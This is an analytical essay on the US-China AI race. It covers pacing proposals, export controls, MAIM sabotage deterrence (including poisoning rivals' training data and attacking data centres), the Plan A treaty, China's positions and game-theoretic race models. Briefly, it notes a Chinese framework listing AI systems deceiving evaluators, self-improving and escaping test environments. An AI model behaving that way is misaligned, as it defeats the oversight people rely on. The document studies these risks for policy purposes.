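Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay and Trump rejected it. China's state press called it a Cold War playbook. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but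 it doesn't show that the limits are wrong.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed US legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI. Amodei again asked for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although two months earlier a full pause had been the highest of his four levels.

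### Whether seeking a lead provokes the race

Max Tegmark answered the entente plan in his October 2024 essay *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that the plan is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that wins the race gets a system that nobody controls. He would rather have the United States and China each set binding safety standards for their own companies, out of self-interest, and build AI tools that people can control.

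Amodei has since accepted much of this danger, but not Tegmark's conclusion. He believes developers can build AI safely if they take enough time, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The disagreement matters because a one-year lead is worth a lot if controlling a superintelligence takes one more year of work, but almost nothing if it takes twenty.

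Other critics think that seeking a lead creates the race. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, says the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins helped lock the United States and China into a struggle for dominance. The New Indian Express cites a formal model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its cases, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. The newspaper notes that Amodei's essay nevertheless has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

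Supporters of a lead reply that a close race is the most dangerous kind. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that tighter chip controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. A rival with no hope of catching up has less reason to take risks with safety, but Katzke and Futerman warn that it may attack the leader's data centres instead. A rival also has strong reason to hurry while the lead is still growing.

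The case for getting ahead first depends largely on whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's leaders don't really believe in it and plan to stay one or two years behind in models while putting AI to use faster in factories and weapons. If so, the United States has room to slow down now, but could lose it by persuading Beijing that superintelligence will be decisive.

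### What chip controls have achieved

China has steadily narrowed the gap in AI despite export controls, according to NDTV, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot now offer models close to the American frontier. This counts against the claim that the controls widen America's lead, but China might have caught up completely without them. In 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's success made export controls "even more existentially important", as ChinaTalk quotes him.

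That reply would fit almost any result, so it needs a test. The controls have also been leaky, since Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and the US government has not punished smuggling there severely. If Washington closed these routes and Chinese models then fell further behind, that would be good evidence that the controls work. If the gap stayed at six or seven months, chips would probably matter less than what Chinese developers learn from American developers.

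Another danger is that controls increase the American lead now but reduce it later. Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in chips, and Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. This may not worry someone who expects the critical period within a few years, but if that period comes in the late 2030s, China may no longer need American chips.

The United States could also use chip controls as leverage. Salib argues that it must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to bring China into a mutual pacing deal. Such a threat works only if Washington would lift it when China agrees. Amodei wants to keep the controls whatever happens in the talks, which gives China little to gain on chips by slowing down. But a government that sells chips for trade concessions can no longer offer them in return for restraint. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*,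 published in December 2026, describes a US choice between making technology deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and expects a middle path. That path could easily give up part of the US lead without getting any safety in return.

### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In the clearest early case, Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. A developer can give up a lead on purpose, but this delay did little to postpone the race because a competitor did not wait. Amodei's second step, agreement among companies in democratic countries, is meant to solve this problem.

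Better evidence would be a case where a developer delayed a model by a known amount, used the time to find and fix a serious danger, and was still ahead at the end. The test is harder for a country because its government has to be willing to let its lead shrink. The Trump administration wants the lead for its own sake, so it could adopt every chip control that Amodei asks for and still refuse to use even a month of the extra lead for safety work.

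The present lead is also shorter than the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. If China is six or seven months behind, the United States can't slow down by a year or two and stay ahead unless China slows down too, either because it has less to copy or because it has agreed to.

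## The case for restraint backed by threats

China and the United States might also slow down because each expects the other to sabotage its AI projects if it doesn't. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

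Under MAIM, each state only has to believe that the other can and would wreck its project, not that the other will keep its promises.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a state whose rival is close to building a superintelligence. The state suffers whether the rival loses control of it or uses it to dominate everyone else, so it has reason to stop the project without waiting to see which happens. The argument therefore also applies to a government that fears only domination and dismisses loss of control as science fiction.

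The clearest trigger for sabotage is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. One state could then gain a lead that nobody can close. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, from the mildest to the most violent:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with training data, models or chip factories, so that the finished system performs badly. The model for this is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
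3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre itself, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. The state threatens other things its rival values, or begins wider hostilities.

The paper argues that states are already in this situation, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

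Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. They want governments to tell each other what the escalation ladder is, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They recommend building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberweapons, which would make missiles less necessary. They also want states to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and to keep chips away from rogue regimes that might not respond to threats.

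The paper argues that voluntary moratoria are unlikely to work, because militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would ban. In its best case, the standoff lasts until relations improve, and states could then build a superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

### How certain the threat has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a state got 4 if it raced while its rival held back, and 3 if both held back. Suppose the rival now responds to racing with sabotage, which succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the racing state with 0. Racing alone then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *p*), which is less than 3 once *p* is above one quarter. The threat could therefore deter racing even if sabotage were more likely to fail than to succeed.

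But MAIM assumes that the winner gets a decisive advantage, which may be worth far more than 4. The more that advantage is worth, the more likely sabotage must be to succeed for holding back to be the better choice. If it is worth 100, racing alone is worth 100(1 − *p*), and sabotage has to succeed more than 97 percent of the time.

A heavier punishment makes up for some of this uncertainty. If a failed bid leaves the state with −100 instead of 0, racing is worth 100 − 200*p*, and the threat works once *p* is above about 49 percent. This is a reason to extend the ladder beyond data centres to other things the rival values. Doing so also brings back the risk of a great-power war, which the milder steps should help to avoid.

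### Plan A: an agreement with a threat behind it

*AI 2040: Plan A* makes the threat part of an agreement. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the plan described by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of it, the two governments begin by limiting who can use AI chips. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them into licensed data centres. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AI about as capable as the greatest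 human geniuses, and use it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Each country sends auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

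The threat against data centres is meant to stop either country from leaving the deal and racing. Under what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, each country can destroy the other's computing power but must expect to lose its own in return. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this "a version of MAIM".

The plan needs such a threat because it lets both countries keep building data centres. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose objection appears in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, compares the extra computing power to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, either country could quickly switch it to the research the deal had held back. With the threat in place, a country that did so could lose the chips it needed to race. Davidson's worry also suggests limiting the number of chips in the first place instead.

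The threat affects where the data centres go. Kyle Corbitt, a reader quoted by thezvi, doubts that Canadians would let China build thousands of data centres in their country if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees an advantage in this kind of off switch because a government that uses it loses its own computing power too, so it can't shut down only its enemies.

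### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence stops states from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM has to stop them from building dangerous AI. An AI project may also become dangerous gradually, without a definite starting point like that of a nuclear attack.

Radar stations in places such as Siberia and Greenland would detect a nuclear missile attack, and each side knows that the other would see it coming. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, compares AI to a case where the only sign of a nuclear launch is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that somebody might have launched. Nuclear deterrence would work much less well in that case. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are computing.

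A missile can cross the world in about half an hour, so leaders have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Sabotage can work at a much wider range of speeds. Cutting the power stops a training run at once, while corrupted data may do its damage over months. Slow methods give governments time to check their information and talk, but they may not work in time if AI systems have begun to improve themselves quickly.

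A country could not recover from a full nuclear attack in any useful time, but an AI project can replace its chips and restore its model from a copy kept elsewhere. On the estimates in the last section, destroying half of America's computing power would set the country back only four to seven months, and China would have to destroy four fifths of that computing power to draw level. MAIM would therefore probably require repeated attacks, and each one would give the victim more reason to hide its projects and hit back. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts that the nuclear model applies to AI.

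### Deciding when a project has gone too far

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. AI research could pass from mostly human to fully automated without any obvious moment for a rival to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the scheme needs a threshold that rivals can detect early enough to stop a project before AI becomes smarter than humans. States will threaten ordinary commercial work if they set the threshold too low, and may act too late if they set it too high.

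Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that governments will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the task is to keep the resulting standoff stable. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but two governments that are ready to attack can still disagree about when an attack is justified.

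Plan A has a similar problem. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 to build AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should contain rules for settling such disputes, as the World Trade Organization's does, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

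A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. Openness about research, combined with the threat, would be a significant improvement on the present, the team member added, even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. That may be true, but before putting its economy at risk, a government would probably want to know what the other side could punish it for.

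### Hidden projects

MAIM also depends on states finding each other's AI projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than the people who proposed MAIM acknowledge. A state may miss a secret project or attack a harmless one by mistake.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that frontier AI needs enormous data centres and that AI companies are easy to spy on. A single unknown flaw in an office chat program or a phone could expose most companies' work. This reply is strong as long as the best models need city-sized data centres, but it gets weaker as chips and methods improve. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements without trust become impossible once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. Plan A proposes to finish its work before then, within a decade or two.

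Even a visible project may not belong to the government being threatened. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that many private companies make the main decisions about AI in the United States. IAPS expects Washington to take more control if China begins sabotaging American projects, but deterrence has to work before the first attack.

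### Early strikes and escalation

If a rival is burying its data centres, a worried government has reason to attack before construction ends. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hardening a data centre is so slow and expensive that no project will become safe overnight, and that cyberattacks give governments an alternative to missiles. But they also say that a project is open to sabotage during the long construction period, and this vulnerability makes an early strike attractive.

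A state might want Plan A's threat carried out for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The plan's critic imagines that China depends less on AI chips than the United States does. China could then gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' computing power. The critic also thinks Beijing might fear that an unstable American president would use the threat on a whim. Buterin points out that the attacker loses its own chips too, but this answers the critic only if both sides have about as much to lose.

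Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep a conflict from spreading by having an escalation ladder that all sides know and by placing data centres far from cities. Yet they also favour secret cyberattacks, because training runs often fail anyway and the victim may not notice the sabotage. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it can't deter a government that doesn't know it happened. A government whose training run fails by accident may also blame its rival and retaliate.

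MAIM therefore needs a threat that is believable enough to stop a race but that governments almost never carry out.

### An alternative to agreement or a way to enforce one

Much of what would keep MAIM stable depends on rivals cooperating, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not long treaty negotiations. Both sides have to know the escalation ladder, allow inspections and accept that some AI projects are harmless. Attacking without any of this would be close to what the AI Futures Project calls Plan B, in which the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time. That might slow China down, but it would give neither country a reason to limit itself.

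MAIM is therefore better understood as a way to enforce an agreement, even an informal one. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international ban on large training runs, enforced by countries that would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI treats his proposal as a forerunner of MAIM.

Threats of punishment can help enforce a deal, but they don't settle its terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries facing a common danger must still agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and how to divide the gains. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, which Washington may refuse. A deal that kept the United States far ahead would look to Beijing like containment.

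Sabotage is also the most dangerous way to enforce an agreement, so it makes sense only where milder penalties would fail. One milder penalty is to resume racing, which can punish a cheater that gains a few months' lead. But this wouldn't work if the cheater could gain a decisive advantage in those months, because the other side couldn't catch up in time.

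## How China and states without frontier AI see it

The "Team Humanity" idea applies to nearly two hundred states, but only the United States and China could decide to hold frontier AI back. The other states would also suffer in a catastrophe, though most of them could neither cause nor stop it.

The Chinese government says it also speaks for states without frontier AI. China (2025) told a United Nations commission that the governance of AI bears on the fate of all humanity, repeating the words of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

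### What Beijing asks for

Beijing sees both exclusion from AI and harm from AI as dangers to the world. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". If AI is a public good, a country that keeps others from it wrongs them, and Beijing sees American chip controls as such a wrong.

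Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to the argument against racing when he warned the World Economic Forum in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). He wanted countries to write the rules for AI within the United Nations.

President Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of China's view on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant work to "forestall loss of control". He also asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and warns of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries are left behind.

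Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If a hundred countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. He compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability" and did not ask anyone to slow down, so he was not offering the restraint that a stag hunt requires.

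### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang had proposed a new international body at the same conference a year earlier. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* presented the body as a way to counter Western rule-making and offer developing countries training, research partnerships and open models.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The full list is in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

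| Region | Founding members | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
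| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every member of the European Union did not join the organization. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The organization's three priorities are building members' AI skills, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. Its founding agreement mentions safety, but none of the three priorities would limit what anyone may build.

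In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the organization as a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than most of Beijing's earlier attempts, but won't be convinced until the organization has a broader range of members. According to the newsletter axrlab, the organization has no future as a globally legitimate body.

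The larger problem for preventing a catastrophe is which countries are missing. By The Korea Times' rough figures, even a strict agreement among all 37 members would cover at most a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity, and China has most of that share.

### Whether Beijing fears a catastrophe

Beijing benefits from talking about AI safety whether or not it fears the risks, because doing so supports its claim to lead the developing world and makes American export controls look selfish. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and gave it more attention once the models neared the frontier and China wanted credibility abroad. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

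Chinese officials' writing for readers at home is better evidence of their views than their remarks to foreign guests. On 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay in a magazine managed by China's internet regulator. He listed six main risks, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that the first was "hostile forces" using fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new cyber risks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*.

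*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, describes people using AI to tear society apart as a more immediate fear for Beijing than a rogue system. This fear looks sincere, but Washington doesn't share the danger, because the United States loses little if invented rumours weaken the Communist Party.

The two fears could still overlap, because the Party would not control an AI system that nobody controls. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the DigiChina forum that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's mention of "loss of control" over AI is new and probably refers to misbehaving systems, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment as Western safety researchers understand it.

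In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of development the journal warned about.

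China's domestic rules are similarly mixed. The tech analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that a national standards committee has published a safety framework that lists as risks AI systems improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments. That framework is guidance, whereas the binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, and they let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. They don't seem to cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, for instance to design the next model. Like US regulation, they also don't give outside evaluators an ongoing presence inside laboratories.

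Chinese safeguards can be weaker in practice too. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. MacCarthy and Schonander still think Beijing may be ready for serious talks, because it has regulated generative AI since 2023 and keeps updating its rules.

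The evidence suggests that Beijing's warnings are more than diplomacy, but it gives much less reason to think that Beijing would accept a slower pace of AI development.

### A common vocabulary of risk

The most concrete Chinese proposal of the autumn came from Liu Chong, who directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to Chen's ministry. The South China Morning Post reported it on 30 September 2026. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Korean journalist 최, gives a detailed account based on that report.

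Liu wants the United States and China to agree on definitions before rules. They would settle how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or share its core technology or model parameters (the learned numbers needed to copy a model). He thinks AI is changing too fast for fixed red lines and prefers a response that governments adjust as the risk changes.

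Liu goes further than Xi did in Shanghai by including the point at which training should stop. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (parameters) and training processes. A shared vocabulary avoids this obstacle because it requires no such access, but for the same reason neither government could use it to check whether the other's models are dangerous. A threshold that moves with the risk is also easier to dispute than a fixed one. Liu wants American companies to disclose risks first, because many of their best models are closed. Washington may see going first as a one-sided concession.

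At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The two groups met 14 times between 2019 and June 2026, and each published three reports on terminology, according to 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Comparing definitions shows where the countries misunderstand each other, but governments would still have to choose one definition for each term.

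Li Yan, who heads another institute at CICIR, comes close to the "Team Humanity" claim. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she argues that all humanity would bear the consequences of any serious AI accident, so a single country has almost no room for trial and error. She wants China and the United States to notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios. She also wants them to help developing countries with computing power and training, partly because places with weak governance could endanger everyone else.

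### States that bear the risk without building the systems

A state without frontier AI can't win the race, so it gives up no decisive advantage if the leaders stop. In the earlier games it has no option to race, but it suffers from a catastrophe like everyone else. One might therefore expect such states to push hardest for restraint.

States without frontier AI mostly ask for access to it. Chatham House finds that many developing countries prioritize computing power, training data and infrastructure over writing their own rules. It also finds that middle powers, states with some economic weight but no leading position in AI, no longer want strict governance because they fear being shut out. This is understandable, because a health minister can see what a country loses this year without AI, while the danger of a catastrophe is uncertain and would come from laboratories abroad.

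States without frontier AI also want a say in the rules. The UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none (*治理人工智能，助力造福人类*, 2024). The African Union asked in 2024 for global rules that "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks China's offer of inclusion matters to such countries, but doubts that Beijing would put diversity above its own political preferences. She can't imagine it supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model free of Chinese data.

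Widening access to AI can conflict with safety. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, whose Shanghai speech appears in The Star's *Competition alone won’t secure the future of AI*, praises China's open models for preventing a few companies or one country from controlling AI. He also says that nobody knows how to control advanced AI. Anyone can download an open model, including people who want to make a pathogen, and the developer can't take it back. Capping the capabilities of open models would reduce that danger, but it would most hurt countries that can't build their own models.

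The United Nations offers these states information about AI and a part in discussing its governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts review the evidence each year without prescribing policy, and every member state can take part in the dialogue. The panel could help a government with no AI laboratories judge the danger without relying on Washington, Beijing or the companies. But Chatham House notes that companies still own most of the technical evaluations, and that the UN generally can't override states on technology. Because the UN works by consensus, it may also agree only on measures that no state opposes.

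### Pressure from a coalition of middle powers

Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to form a coalition and press the United States and China to stop developing it. A few of these countries have some leverage. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, are essential to making the best chips, and they could make further supplies depend on an agreement.

Middle powers that supply chip equipment would have to put this condition to both the United States and China. Withholding equipment from China alone would widen the American lead, which is what Amodei wants, and give Washington no new reason to stop. Pressuring the United States is harder because many middle powers depend on it for AI and defence. Chatham House describes the US-led "Pax Silica" as a partnership based on supply chains and economic advantage, so countries with leverage over chips have reason to use that leverage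 to get better access.

Each middle power would also benefit from restraint even if it did nothing to bring it about, so each has reason to let others risk American or Chinese retaliation. Withholding equipment would take time to work, because the United States and China could keep using the chips they already have.

### Whether regional bodies agree about catastrophe

Aleksei Turobov, a researcher at Cambridge, sees more agreement among states than talk of a race suggests. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), he reports on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), NATO and the G20. He found that the bodies wanted broadly the same things: accountable algorithms, help for workers, data protection, cooperation on security, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. He had expected them to divide along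 geopolitical lines.

These bodies choose different means. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC has officials authorise AI-assisted decisions, ASEAN requires that citizens know when AI affects them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turobov calls such rules functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and contest decisions. He argues that countries can cooperate without making their rules identical. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) therefore propose cooperating one policy field at a time.

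His list of shared priorities does not include catastrophic risk. The closest item is security cooperation, which he links to terrorists and other groups that may soon run capable AI on ordinary computers. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China and Russia, has adopted similarly general aims, which a government could endorse whether it was racing to develop AI or holding back. Its AI declaration, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, calls for investment, respect for sovereignty, "safe and responsible AI" and a balance between development and security.

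Functional equivalence also works less well for catastrophes. A country's poor transparency rules mostly harm its own citizens, but poor controls on a superintelligence would harm everyone, so other governments need to know that those controls work. Turobov gives the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of governments deploying AI quickly and then writing rules from experience, but governments can learn this way only if enough people and institutions survive the first failure.

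## When stopping serves a state's own interest

A government can want AI to be safe and still do better by racing. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when even a state that cares only about itself would choose to stop. In most of their models, a few players each choose once how cautious to be. These models show which beliefs would make stopping the better choice and how strongly a government would have to hold them, but they can't predict what the US or China will do.

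### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions under which rivals are more likely to cooperate. They wrote about AI companies, which in their sense cooperate if each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, even while they compete in everything else. Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating is the better choice if

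*p* × (payoff when both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff from cooperating alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff from defecting alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff when both defect).

Each condition changes one part of this comparison. Applied to two states, they might look like this:

| Condition | What changes | Example for two states |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is higher | Each can see that the other is keeping to a limit |
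| Shared upside | Cooperating together pays more | Both countries will be able to use the safe AI that results |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | A state that stops first can still catch up if its rival cheats |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone pays less | A few months' lead brings little military power |
| Shared downside | Defecting together pays less | Both governments expect a race to end badly |

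A company that skimps on safety can lose customers, pay fines or face lawsuits. Askell and colleagues think such penalties are the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Rival states have no regulator above them, so something else has to reduce the gain from cheating, such as doubts about what a lead is worth.

More trust doesn't always help, because in a game of chicken, a state has more reason to race when it becomes more confident that its rival will give way. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, because a little cheating can then decide who comes first.

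### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that several later ones build on. In it, teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no safety work) to 1 (complete safety work). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that it then causes a disaster is one minus its safety level.

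A team gets 1 if it builds AI successfully, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer the disaster.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *μ* is 2. At this value, capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by giving up all its safety work.

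| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two rivals, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five rivals, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the teams are. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

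These patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the risk can be lower if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead almost guarantees victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that unless a race is highly decisive, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to keep them secret, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this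 benefit outweighs the harm done when states learn they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the trailing state takes less care than the leader. In a perfectly decisive race with open knowledge, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The follower's safety level is the leader's multiplied by (1 − enmity). With a gap of 0.45 and enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower chooses 0.05.

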